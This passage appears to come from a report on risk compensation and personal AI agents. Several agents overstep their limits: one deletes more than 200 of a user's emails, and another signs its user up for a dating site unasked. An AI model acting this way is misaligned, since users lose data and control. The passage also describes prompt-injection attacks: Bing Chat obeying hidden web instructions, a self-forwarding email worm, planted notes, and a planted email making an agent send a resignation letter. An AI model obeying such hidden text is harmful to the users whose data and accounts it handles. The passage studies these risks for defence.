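The government expected an increase in belt use from 68 to 90 percent to save 5,536 lives a year, but Cohen and Einav estimated that it would save only 1,500 to 3,000. Even if compensation explained the entire difference, the increase would still save about a quarter to a half as many lives as expected, which contradicts Wilde.

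The study can't exclude a small effect on pedestrians and cyclists, because its estimates for them are less precise. The United States had only about 5,000 deaths outside cars each year, compared with 35,000 inside them. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced the results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside the car by 5 to 9 percent, and the main estimates again showed no effect on anyone else. But when the researchers gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates linked a change from weaker to stronger enforcement with more deaths outside the car.

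Some drivers have also compensated in experiments. Streff and Geller asked people to drive go-karts around a track, and those who first drove without a belt sped up after putting one on. Janssen observed drivers on 105 kilometres of Dutch motorway and found that people who normally went without a belt drove faster when they had to wear one. These experiments don't contradict the results from the United States, because belts can have a large overall benefit even if people drive somewhat faster when wearing them.

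### Taxis with anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. Aschenbrenner and Biehl's test of them on Munich taxis is probably the best evidence for strong compensation. Their paper, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, describes the study as a test of Wilde's theory. The researchers chose these brakes because they had performed well in trials but were not yet common.

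Part of the taxi fleet had anti-lock brakes, and the cars were otherwise identical. Drivers were assigned to cars at random, according to *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (Evans, 1998). This matters because, when drivers choose their own cars, cautious people may be more willing to pay for safety equipment, or reckless people may feel they need it. Hoy (2023) separates this selection effect from the equipment's effect on driving. Most studies of privately owned cars have trouble telling the two apart.

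The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced someone to act quickly to avoid a collision. Measured by accidents alone, this looks like an elasticity of about 1. The result is less clear when severity is included. Evans writes that the crashes the brakes apparently caused were milder than those they prevented, so total harm probably fell. However, Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid reports no difference in severity in a one-year extension of the study.

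In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the road between the city and its airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by an average of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without. At 90 kilometres an hour, that is 15 metres closer. Because the study didn't randomly assign the brakes, it can't establish that they caused the difference.

American crash records are harder to explain by compensation alone. Evans compared seven General Motors models from their last year without anti-lock brakes and their first year with them as standard. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 percent less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops quickly is easier to hit from behind, even if its driver is careful. Anti-lock brakes were also associated with a 39 percent increase in the relative risk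 of rolling over, which might reflect faster driving.

In another study of General Motors cars, Farmer and colleagues found that anti-lock brakes reduced crashes that killed people outside the car and increased crashes that killed people inside it. Peltzman had found the opposite shift after the 1960s rules, so compensation does not always move the danger from drivers to other people.

### Bicycle helmets

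Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested whether wearing a helmet affects behaviour that the helmet can't make safer. They told 80 participants that the study was about eye tracking and gave each a fake tracker, mounted at random on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Participants then pressed a button to inflate a balloon on a screen. Each press earned them pretend money, which they lost if the balloon burst before they stopped.

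Participants wearing helmets pressed an average of 40.4 times on balloons that didn't burst, compared with 31.1 for those wearing caps. The helmet group also said they were keener on exciting experiences. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet brought safety to mind without the wearer noticing.

The participants in this experiment did not ride bicycles, and those who took too much risk lost only pretend money. Gamble and Walker wrote that the finding would need to be replicated in real settings before anyone applied it to people using protective equipment.

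Outdoor experiments have had less consistent results. Fyhri and Phillips had people ride downhill with and without a helmet. Those who usually wore one rode more slowly without it, but the others rode no faster when they put one on. Messiah and colleagues filmed 587 cyclists in a French trial and found that men with helmets rode 2.4 kilometres an hour faster, but women with helmets did not ride faster. The researchers concluded that the extra speed was unlikely to cancel the helmet's protection. Neither study repeated the balloon experiment, so they can't confirm or refute its result.

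Pless (2016) apologised in *Correction* for misquoting Gamble and Walker in an article that rejected risk compensation. The article's broader case does not depend on those quotations.

### Why Wilde's theory fails

Pless, an epidemiologist at McGill University, argued that people could not be offsetting every safety measure, because far fewer people now die from injuries. Accidental injuries killed about 40 of every 100,000 Canadian children and adolescents in each decade from 1920 to 1980, and the rate later fell to between 15 and 20. Better medical care or less time spent outdoors could explain some of that decline, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people aim for a fixed level of risk.

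Wilde doesn't explain how people set their target level of risk or how a researcher could measure it. A supporter could therefore reply that the target must have fallen when accidents did. If targets can change whenever accidents do, no accident statistics could disprove the theory.

Sweden's experience is weak evidence for the same reason. It suggests that drivers take more care when the roads feel dangerous, but Peltzman and Adams would expect that too. A simulator study in Hoyes's *Risk homeostasis theory* supports Wilde more directly, since participants more than made up for a change in risk on some measures of driving. But Wilde's theory predicts that people will compensate only enough to return to their target level of risk, and the participants could not be hurt in a simulated crash.

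Peltzman's original estimate has not held up well either. Robertson (1977) notes in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that other researchers had found large reductions in deaths inside cars. Garbacz (1985) reran Peltzman's model with richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham did find some offsetting, but far too little to cancel out the lives saved inside cars.

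These results don't rule out partial compensation. Street lighting shows why it is useful to distinguish partial from full compensation, though Pless regarded the distinction as unhelpful. On a road in Norway, researchers recorded the speeds of 273,780 vehicles before and after workers installed lights. Drivers went faster with the lights and said they were somewhat less alert. But drivers gave up only part of the added safety, since a review of other lighting schemes found that they reduced injury accidents in the dark by an average of 28 percent.

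The evidence therefore supports the weaker part of Peltzman's theory, that people sometimes offset part of a protection by taking more risk, and Adams's view that the response varies. It does not support a general law that people cancel every protection.

### When people compensate

Hedlund, in a survey published in 2000, proposed four conditions that make compensation more likely:

- people notice the protection;
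- it affects how they feel or how they perform the task;
- they have something to gain by changing their behaviour;
- nobody stops them from changing it.

Brakes meet these conditions better than airbags. A driver feels the brakes working on every trip and can drive faster because of them, but an airbag does nothing until a crash. Several studies found more compensation for equipment that prevents accidents than for equipment that only makes them less harmful. The evidence on airbags is mixed, though. Peterson and colleagues found signs that drivers of cars with airbags drove more aggressively, but their insurance data showed an effect in only two of four yearly comparisons.

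Gamble and Walker's experiment is an exception to Hedlund's first condition, because its participants apparently didn't think of the helmet as protection. But one laboratory result is not enough to discard the condition.

Equipment that takes over part of a task can also make people less attentive. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. In a simulator study by Nilsson, drivers using it reacted too late to stationary traffic and crashed more often than those without it, even though the researchers had told them about the system's limits. When Stanton and colleagues made such a system fail, 4 of 12 drivers hit the car in front. These drivers had not necessarily chosen to take more risk, and may just have expected the system to handle the situation.

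### From roads to computers

A direct test of risk compensation in computer security would randomly give some people a protection and measure whether they took more risks than people without it. None of the security experiments in the previous section did this, so they are weak evidence for risk compensation.

These sources contain only hints of risk compensation, such as the workers who trusted an unknown program partly because their antivirus software had not flagged it. They don't show how the same people would have behaved without the protection, or without believing they had it. People who already take risks may also be more likely to install security software.

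Applying the theory to personal agents therefore relies mainly on an analogy with driving. The analogy seems reasonable under Hedlund's conditions. A user who sets up a protection, such as a sandbox or a separate computer, knows it is there and may feel safer. Each new permission lets the agent do more, and usually nobody else has to approve it.

Risk compensation predicts that people who believe they are protected will grant an agent more access than they otherwise would. If the protection works and the extra access offsets only part of its benefit (an elasticity below 1), they will still be safer than before. If the protection does less than they believe, their expected loss could be greater than if they had never installed it.

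## What experts warned about agents, 2023 to 2025

Security researchers described the main danger of personal agents in February 2023, almost three years before OpenClaw appeared. They and later experts explained clearly how an attack could happen but said much less about how likely one was.

### Instructions hidden in what a program reads

Early work on prompt injection mostly concerned people who typed the instructions into a chatbot themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker could instead leave instructions where someone else's program would read them, such as on a web page or in an email. They called this indirect prompt injection. The victim might only ask for a summary of the page.

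The researchers built a mock assistant that could search the web, read and send email, look up contacts and save notes. It used only prepared content and could not reach real systems. They also tested real products, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

Bing Chat followed instructions hidden in a web page and usually kept following them for the rest of the conversation. In one test, it tried to get a name from a user who claimed to be a journalist. It also obeyed hidden instructions of a kind that its filters blocked when a user typed them. A mock assistant forwarded a planted message to the user's contacts, which made the message a worm. In another test, the assistant saved planted text in its notes, and the text affected it again in a later session. An attack on Copilot was less reliable and worked much less well inside large programs.

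Greshake and colleagues mentioned personal assistants that read email, have access to private data and send replies with little oversight. They wrote that effective defences were lacking. They demonstrated that such attacks were possible, but did not measure how often they would succeed or predict how many people would attempt them.

Simon Willison, a programmer who helped name prompt injection in 2022, applied the warning to an actual email assistant two months later. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) discussed a prototype by Justin Alvey that searched a user's email and sent replies when asked aloud, and he asked what it would do if a stranger emailed it instructions. He advised developers to show users each email before sending it, but conceded that this would stop only the more obvious attacks. People who heard about the problem often asked whether it was really that bad.

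### The lethal trifecta

By June 2025, Willison had listed 17 products and features in which researchers had found this kind of weakness, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The companies had fixed almost all of the weaknesses promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. These fixes did not protect people who combined tools from different companies.

Combining tools had become much easier since November 2024, when Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting AI models to other services. *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025) reports that Anthropic designed it to connect the Claude desktop app to local files and simple tools. People were soon using it for email and payments. Developers only later added a system for checking who had permission to use an account, and Samuel Colvin, who helps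 maintain the protocol's software, said they "could have been more deliberate" about it.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advised users never to let an agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal the data.

| What the agent has | Example | What an outsider's hidden instruction could do |
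|---|---|---|
| Private data and untrusted content | Summarises an inbox but can't send anything or go online | Distort the summary, but not take the data |
| Private data and a way to send it out | Emails reports on the user's own files and reads nothing from outside | Nothing, because it never reaches the agent |
| Untrusted content and a way to send data out | Researches the web from a computer with no private files | Misuse the computer, but find nothing private to steal |
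| All three | Reads an inbox and replies to messages | Find private information and send it to the attacker |

Full access to an email account gives an agent all three, because the inbox holds private messages, strangers can write to it and the agent can send replies. Limiting the agent in the earlier inbox-sorting example to writing drafts would remove its ability to send information out, as long as it had no other way to do so, such as web access.

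The rule covers only theft. An agent with access to private data and untrusted content could still delete files if it had permission. The rule also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, such as the one that put Shane Mac's savings balance in a company Slack channel with no attacker involved.

Many companies sell filters that they say catch 95 percent of prompt injections, which Willison calls "very much a failing grade". If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Economist argued in September 2025 that AI engineers should build in extra protection, as Victorian engineers did because they could not trust their iron. Willison objected that attackers, unlike iron, search for the rare case in which a protection fails. A filter can still reduce the number of victims,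 but it is a poor reason to give an agent access that would otherwise seem too dangerous.

### Normalization of deviance

At the end of 2025, no theft through prompt injection had yet made headlines. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, thought people were drawing the wrong conclusion from this. He had published almost daily reports of flaws in AI products, many of them coding tools, in August 2025. Willison collected these reports in *The Summer of Johann*.

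Rehberger borrowed the term "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). NASA officials knew about a problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. They repeatedly approved flights anyway, as Wright recounts in *Normalization of Deviance* (2025). Each flight that returned safely made the problem seem more acceptable. On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew died.

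Rehberger's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, as quoted by Willison (2025), describes companies that let AI models take important actions and gradually drop human checks because "it worked last time". These companies, Rehberger writes, confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Unlike people who have grown used to a warning, the NASA officials still discussed the O-rings, but they had come to accept more risk.

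A run of tasks without harm is evidence that an agent is safe, but not very strong evidence. If the chance of harm were 3 percent per task, an agent would still complete 100 tasks without harm about one time in 20, so 100 harmless tasks can't rule out a risk that high. Even 1,000 harmless tasks can't rule out a risk of 0.3 percent per task.

This calculation also assumes conditions stay the same. Challenger launched on an unusually cold morning, which stiffened its O-rings, so flights in warmer weather were a poor guide. Agents could face a similar change if attackers take more interest in them. *Agentic Email* makes this point about email agents, though its author admits to possibly "being alarmist".

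### Coding tools without approval prompts

Programmers were giving agents broad access to their computers well before OpenClaw appeared. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write software and can run commands on the programmer's computer. In 2025, Claude Code's standard mode required approval every few steps, but both tools had a setting that turned off approval prompts. Anthropic called its setting "dangerously skip permissions", and OpenAI called its own "yolo", short for "you only live once".

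These names are blunt warnings, yet Willison's own use of the setting grew within months. In June 2025, the programmer Armin Ronacher said that skipping permissions made programming far more productive. Willison had not yet "been brave enough" to try it (Willison, 2025, *Agentic Coding*). By October, Willison had used it to complete three projects in 48 hours and was giving a talk that discussed its risks and included a section on why programmers should always use it (Willison, 2025, *Living dangerously with Claude*). At the end of the year, Willison reported using it all the time while remaining well aware of the danger (Willison, 2025, *2025*).

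Willison sometimes took less risk than this suggests. In an April 2026 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, he said he often ran Claude Code on Anthropic's servers, where there was no private data to steal. An agent running in a sandbox without approval prompts can be safer than one with prompts on a computer full of passwords.

Ordinary computers make that kind of separation difficult. *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* (Alpert, 2025) explains that a user has no good way to give an agent access to everything except, say, a password manager and a bank account. Alpert found it unnerving to watch others turn off approval prompts, but usually approved the commands when asked. Codex offered some protection by running commands in a sandbox that, by default, blocked network access and changes to files outside the project.

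Other programmers gave up control in stages as the models improved. The developer who wrote *Dangerously Skip Permissions* stopped writing code in September 2025, stopped reviewing it in November and began skipping permissions in early 2026, each time after Anthropic released a better model. Some people who worry about AI safety also ran coding agents without restrictions. The essay *--dangerously-skip-permissions* accepts that their defence, that today's agents are not yet dangerous, may be true, but it predicts that the danger will grow and asks users to decide in advance where they would stop.

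Later evidence suggests that the prompts protected programmers less than their designers intended. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6 percent refused it. Anthropic calculated that its "auto mode", in which software screens the agent's actions, would have blocked 89 percent of those commands, and made this mode the default on most paid plans. People may be less careful in a study than with their own files, and Anthropic had a product to promote. But the gap between the two rates is large and fits the earlier research on how people respond to frequent warnings.

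Programmers also usually keep earlier versions of their code, which they can restore if an agent breaks something. Most email users have no such protection, so habits that were reasonable with coding agents could be much riskier with an agent that handles a person's mail.

### What companies said about their own products

OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Dane Stuckey, the company's head of security, described several protections. In "logged out mode", the agent worked without the user's account credentials, and "Watch Mode" was meant to keep users attentive when the agent was on sensitive sites. People were already posting successful prompt injections against Atlas on social media.

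Google gave a less prominent warning about Antigravity, a coding tool it released the following month. Willison noted that Google's page for people who report security flaws listed data theft and the running of harmful code through prompt injection as "known issues" that the company was working to fix. Reports of either problem did not qualify for a reward. Few ordinary users would have had a reason to read that page.

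OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes a model the company trained to find weaknesses in the browser's agent. In one test, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI used such findings to retrain the agent, but wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

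That is a remarkable admission from a company promoting the product, but OpenAI put it near the end of the post, after a good deal of reassurance. OpenAI began by describing what the agent could do, and said it wanted people to trust the agent as they would a careful colleague. Right after the admission, it expressed optimism about reducing the risk. It gave no figure for how often attacks succeeded, before or after the update.

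OpenAI ended by advising users to stay logged out when possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". This was sensible, but a logged-out agent can't read anyone's email, and many people want an agent precisely so they can give it broad instructions.

The press treated the same statement as a much larger problem. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, wrote that it raised doubts about whether agents could ever operate safely across the open web. The OECD, which monitors AI incidents internationally, classed the matter only as a hazard in *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), because nobody had reported a specific harm.

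### Probabilities, dates and alternatives

Someone deciding whether to connect an agent to an inbox needs to know how likely a loss is, when the danger might become serious, and whether a safer setup would do the same job. In their main warnings, experts answered only the last question, and not always well.

| Warning | Chance of a loss | Date | Safer way to get the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues, February 2023 | None | None | No effective defence yet |
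| Willison, April 2023 | None | None | Check each email before the assistant sends it |
| Willison, June 2025 | None | None | Avoid combining the three capabilities |
| Alpert, September 2025 | None | None | Run agents on a separate machine, or choose which websites they can use |
| Experts quoted by Olvera, September 2025 | None | None | Approved connections and monitoring, mainly for companies |
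| OpenAI, December 2025 | None | None | Stay logged out, or give narrow tasks |

Experts understandably gave no probabilities, because nobody had a record of losses to calculate them from and attackers can change their behaviour. Willison did write that a model had a "very good chance" of obeying instructions hidden in a web page, but that describes how likely an attack is to work, not how likely a user is to encounter one. Without an estimate of how often users would encounter attacks, nobody could do Herley's calculation of whether a precaution was worth the time.

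The alternatives were more useful, though most took extra work or made the agent less capable. Google DeepMind proposed a more ambitious design called CaMeL, in which one model takes the user's requests and can act, while another reads untrusted text but can't act on it. CaMeL tracks which information came from outside and asks the user to approve only the riskier actions. This would preserve more of the benefit with fewer interruptions, but as of April 2026 Willison had not seen a good version of it.

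Developers could also apply the "Agents Rule of Two" without waiting for a new design. Under this rule, which Willison praised in *New prompt injection papers*, an agent must not work unsupervised if, in one session, it needs all three capabilities in a set similar to his "lethal trifecta". Willison had found it "frustratingly difficult" to explain prompt injection to developers. Many guessed from the name that it meant tricking a chatbot into saying something rude, and concluded that it did not concern them. He chose "lethal trifecta" partly because nobody could guess its meaning without looking it up.

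### The cost of repeated alarms

Critics could reply that experts had predicted disaster too often, and Willison supplied some of the evidence. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) offered a rare dated forecast that coding agents would suffer a security failure comparable to the Challenger disaster within a year. Willison also admitted to predicting every six months that an attack would make headlines and being wrong each time, which had gone on for three years by April 2026.

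Six failed forecasts are a good reason to doubt the timing of the next one. If the chance of such an attack had been 50 percent in every half-year, the probability of six quiet periods in a row would have been less than 2 percent. With a 10 percent chance, it would have been about 53 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against claims that disaster was imminent, but much weaker evidence against a moderate risk, especially one that could grow as more people used agents.

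The experts had also been right about the weakness itself, since researchers kept finding it in real products. Browsers, by contrast, had shown certificate warnings for harmless errors, but the two kinds of warning could feel much the same to a user who never suffered an attack.

It is harder to show that the failed forecasts made people ignore later warnings. In April 2023, before anyone could have tired of hearing about prompt injection, people were already questioning how serious it was. Lenny Rachitsky, who interviewed Willison in April 2026, had devoted an earlier episode to the subject and compared the calm so far to a turkey's confidence before Thanksgiving. Even so, he had bought a computer to run OpenClaw and given it read-only access to a work inbox, which he acknowledged was "dangerous in theory".

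## OpenClaw and its users, January to August 2026

Rachitsky was one of many people who bought a computer just to run OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started the program as a weekend project in November 2025. By the end of January 2026, security companies were finding thousands of copies open to the public internet.

### How a weekend project spread

OpenClaw runs on a laptop, a spare computer or a rented server, and users instruct it through a chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. On the OpenClaw website, Steinberger promised "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." and contrasted the program with services that keep a user's data on a company's servers. These claims were only partly true for people who connected OpenClaw to a commercial model, because the provider still received whatever text the agent sent to the model.

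Steinberger first called the program Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic's lawyers objected, and OpenClaw three days later because he felt that Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue".

By then OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and star projects they like. The project's own site had drawn two million visitors in a week. Willison called the adoption "incredible", especially given how hard the program was to set up. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 330,000 stars by May, and the count passed 370,000 by August. Stars measure interest better than use, since anyone with a GitHub account can give one without installing the program.

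Users' accounts help explain the appeal. One wrote on Reddit that giving OpenClaw a pair of hands "has freed up my hands". Another had the agent build replacements for applications that would have cost between $20 and $200 a month. The same people often praised OpenClaw and warned about it. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's report for the security company Bitsight, describes online influencers who recommended running the agent on a rented server while telling viewers it had "absolutely no guardrails".

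Cruz also noticed that many users seemed to have bought a Mac mini, a small Apple desktop computer, specifically for OpenClaw. A dedicated computer keeps the agent away from the files on the user's main computer, but it doesn't protect an email account, because an agent signed in to the account can reach the messages from any machine.

### What it could reach by default

OpenClaw's default settings tightly restricted who could contact the agent but placed few limits on what it could do. The table shows the defaults in the OpenClaw documentation as of May 2026.

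| Situation | Default setting |
|---|---|
| Someone tries to open the control panel | Only a person on the same computer can connect, with a password or token |
| A stranger sends the agent a direct message | The agent ignores it until the user approves the sender |
| The agent wants to run a command on the computer | It runs the command without an approval prompt |
| The agent works with files and programs | It works outside a sandbox unless the user sets one up |

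The first two settings keep strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but they don't block instructions hidden in an email or web page that the agent reads for its owner. In the documentation, the developers described this problem, called prompt injection, as unsolved and advised users to assume that someone could manipulate the model.

They also published a stricter configuration that users could copy in about a minute. It blocked commands and most file access, and users could then restore individual tools as needed. But users had to find and choose this configuration, as administrators had to with Microsoft's optional macro block in 2016, and it removed much of what had made the agent attractive.

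The developers were open about the danger. The setup screen carried a prominent warning, and Steinberger wrote that "most non-techies should not install this". A maintainer known as Shadow warned on Discord, a chat service, that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line. Cruz believes most users clicked through the setup warnings to get the program running. Cruz offers no observations of this, but the research on browser warnings makes it plausible.

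### Installations open to the internet

Many users wanted to open the control panel from anywhere. The documentation recommended a private connection for this, but some people put the panel directly on the public internet, where scanning companies could find it.

The companies counted in different ways. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* is based on a search for the title of the control panel's web page. Cruz scanned the internet every day for almost two weeks and counted every distinct installation, including those that had since disappeared. Another security company, SecurityScorecard, produced the figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and the much higher one reported soon afterwards in Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026). Later counts appear in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's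 OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) and in *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed system for classifying agents.

| Date in 2026 | Installations | Source | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Control panels online that day |
| 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Cruz | All those seen in daily scans |
| Before 12 February | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine | Installations at 28,663 internet addresses |
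| 12 February | More than 135,000 | Constantinescu | Later SecurityScorecard figure |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Live installations in Censys data |
| Late March | About 500,000 | *ASTELD* | Second-hand report of live checks |

CyberDesserts compared counts from two different companies when it concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53 percent since February, as users responded to the warnings. Censys's figures nearly tripled between the end of January and the end of March, though its second count used a different search. The half-million figure is eight times as high as the Censys count from the same period and has the least support. A cautious estimate is that at least 20,000 installations were exposed at the end of January and about 60,000 two months later.

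Censys found that most exposed control panels still required a token for access. However, Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted one-letter passwords. Steinberger had removed the option to run without a password in the first release under the OpenClaw name, but Cruz found that people were still installing Moltbot, which allowed it.

One Reddit user claimed that OpenClaw's control panel was open by default to anyone who found its address. Censys and the documentation both contradict this. The user may have installed OpenClaw in a way that changed the setting, since *ASTELD* attributes much of the exposure to rented servers and to mistakes in configuring Docker, a tool for packaging software.

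Many owners had also not installed fixes. Techzine described three serious flaws, one of which could give an attacker full control of an agent after its user clicked a malicious link, even if the control panel was not exposed. A version released on 29 January fixed all three, but most of the exposed installations were running older versions. Infosecurity Magazine put the vulnerable share at 63 percent, citing SecurityScorecard, but SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4 percent.

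Users who expected to go unnoticed were mistaken, as camera owners were before Mirai. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy installation and saw the first attempts to probe it within minutes. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches, but this doesn't show that OpenClaw caused the breaches or that the owners lost anything.

### Malicious add-ons

Even users who kept the control panel private could let an attacker in by installing an add-on. OpenClaw's public registry, ClawHub, let anyone with an account more than a week old publish add-ons. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Koi Security began checking the registry in late January and on 1 February disclosed a coordinated campaign of malicious add-ons. These stole saved passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data from Mac and Windows computers. Antiy CERT, another security group,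 soon traced 1,184 of them to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

Later studies gave very different totals. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 66,157 add-ons from ClawHub, using a program to find suspicious ones, then confirming them by running some and inspecting them by hand. *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven registries, including ClawHub. A study by the security company Snyk covered ClawHub and part of another registry. *Technical Report* (2026) gives the same number of confirmed cases as Snyk and explains how reviewers reached it.

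| Date in 2026 | Add-ons examined | Malicious | Who counted, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | Koi Security, in an audit of ClawHub |
| 5 February | Not stated | At least 1,184 | Antiy CERT, by tracing publishers' accounts |
| By March | 3,984 | 76 | Snyk, with each case confirmed by hand |
| March | Seven registries | 400 | *MalSkills*, from 620 suspects reviewed by hand |
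| By October | 66,157 | 627 | Zhao and colleagues, by software, test runs and inspection |

Estimates of the share of malicious add-ons range from 12 percent in Koi Security's audit to less than 1 percent in Zhao and colleagues' study. These figures don't contradict each other, because the registry grew more than twentyfold between the two and the methods differed. Snyk's count is low partly because reviewers did not have time to check everything their software flagged, though it includes each republished copy separately. A few people could also produce an alarming total, since one account published more than half of the add-ons that Antiy CERT traced.

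Automatic scanning alone is a poor guide to whether an add-on is safe. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a comparison of three scanners on 67,453 add-ons. Only one scanner had flagged more than 80 percent of the suspect add-ons, and all three agreed on 0.69 percent. ClawHub introduced its own checks and used VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. *MalSkills* nevertheless reports 262 previously unknown malicious add-ons across ClawHub and two other registries that had security checks.

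News reports about add-ons also confused malicious ones with carelessly written ones. Snyk found at least one security flaw in 36.8 percent of the add-ons it examined, but confirmed malicious content in only about 2 percent. A carelessly written add-on can still put its users at risk.

These studies counted the add-ons people published. They do not show how many users installed a malicious one or what those users lost. The email companies' counts of malicious macros have the same gap.

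### Four hundred and seventy advisories

OpenClaw's own code also had many flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 security advisories, which are notices of weaknesses in a program. Researchers filed 73 between 31 January and 16 February, another 150 by the end of February, and 247 from March to 15 April.

That is more than six a day, about as many fixes as the Kentucky hospital administrator thought in 2003 would occupy one employee full time. OpenClaw's users had less work than this comparison suggests, because a single update could fix many flaws, but a user who fell a few weeks behind could be missing dozens of fixes.

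About half of the advisories concerned two parts of the program. The gateway, which connects the other parts and checks who may use them, accounted for 121, including seven critical flaws. The connections to chat apps accounted for 119. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, much of the trouble arose because each part of OpenClaw applied its own rules about whom and what to trust, so fixing a weakness in one part could leave a similar one elsewhere.

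Only 11 advisories, or 2.3 percent, concerned the text that the model reads, where prompt injection happens. This share is a poor measure of how serious prompt injection was, because OpenClaw's developers usually closed reports of it without action unless the attack also broke through another protection. They regarded the weakness as a known property of language models. The advisories therefore mostly record ordinary programming mistakes, which developers can fix.

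The number of security advisories also reflects how many people were looking for vulnerabilities. OpenClaw passed 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks and attracted security researchers before it had a mature process for handling their reports. A less popular agent with fewer advisories might be no safer.

### The Moltbook leak

Some users exposed their agents through a website they did not control. Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on 28 January as a discussion forum where AI agents would post and people would only read. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, and they checked the site about every half hour.

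On 31 January, the news site 404 Media reported that an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent's account on Moltbook. The forum went offline for repairs and replaced all the agents' keys. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that the database exposed private messages between agents, 1.5 million authentication tokens and 35,000 email addresses. Schlicht had said that an AI assistant wrote all the site's code.

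The tokens belonged to accounts on Moltbook and did not give access to the owners' email or bank accounts. But other agents, some with access to private data, read what those accounts posted, so anyone who hijacked an account could have exposed them to harmful text. A single grant of access can therefore create a risk that no setting on the user's own computer would remove.

About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, an average of 88 each. The site's headline numbers had made the population of agent users look far larger than it was, much as counts of internet addresses had exaggerated the size of the Mirai botnet.

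### Losses without an attacker

The best-known loss of the period was the deletion of more than 200 emails from Summer Yue's inbox. It involved no attacker, malicious add-on or exposed control panel. Denying the agent permission to delete mail would have prevented the loss, and an enforced approval prompt would at least have given Yue a chance to refuse.

Yue works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, so Yue had more reason than most users to know that a model may not follow an instruction. Weeks of trials on a smaller test inbox were a sensible precaution but, like NASA's launches in warmer weather, a poor guide to different conditions. One case can't show how often experts make this mistake, and the press may have covered this one mainly because of Yue's job.

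Other agents did things their users had not thought to forbid. In February, Jack Luo, a computer science student, found that his OpenClaw agent had created a profile for him on an experimental dating site and was screening possible matches. Luo had told it to explore and to join platforms for agents. He said the profile did not represent him authentically.

### What 73,093 Reddit posts show

News reports favour unusual losses, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. Ma and colleagues drew on a broader source, collecting 1,100,308 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names between 31 January and 26 April 2026. They kept only those in which someone described using the agent or trying to use it.

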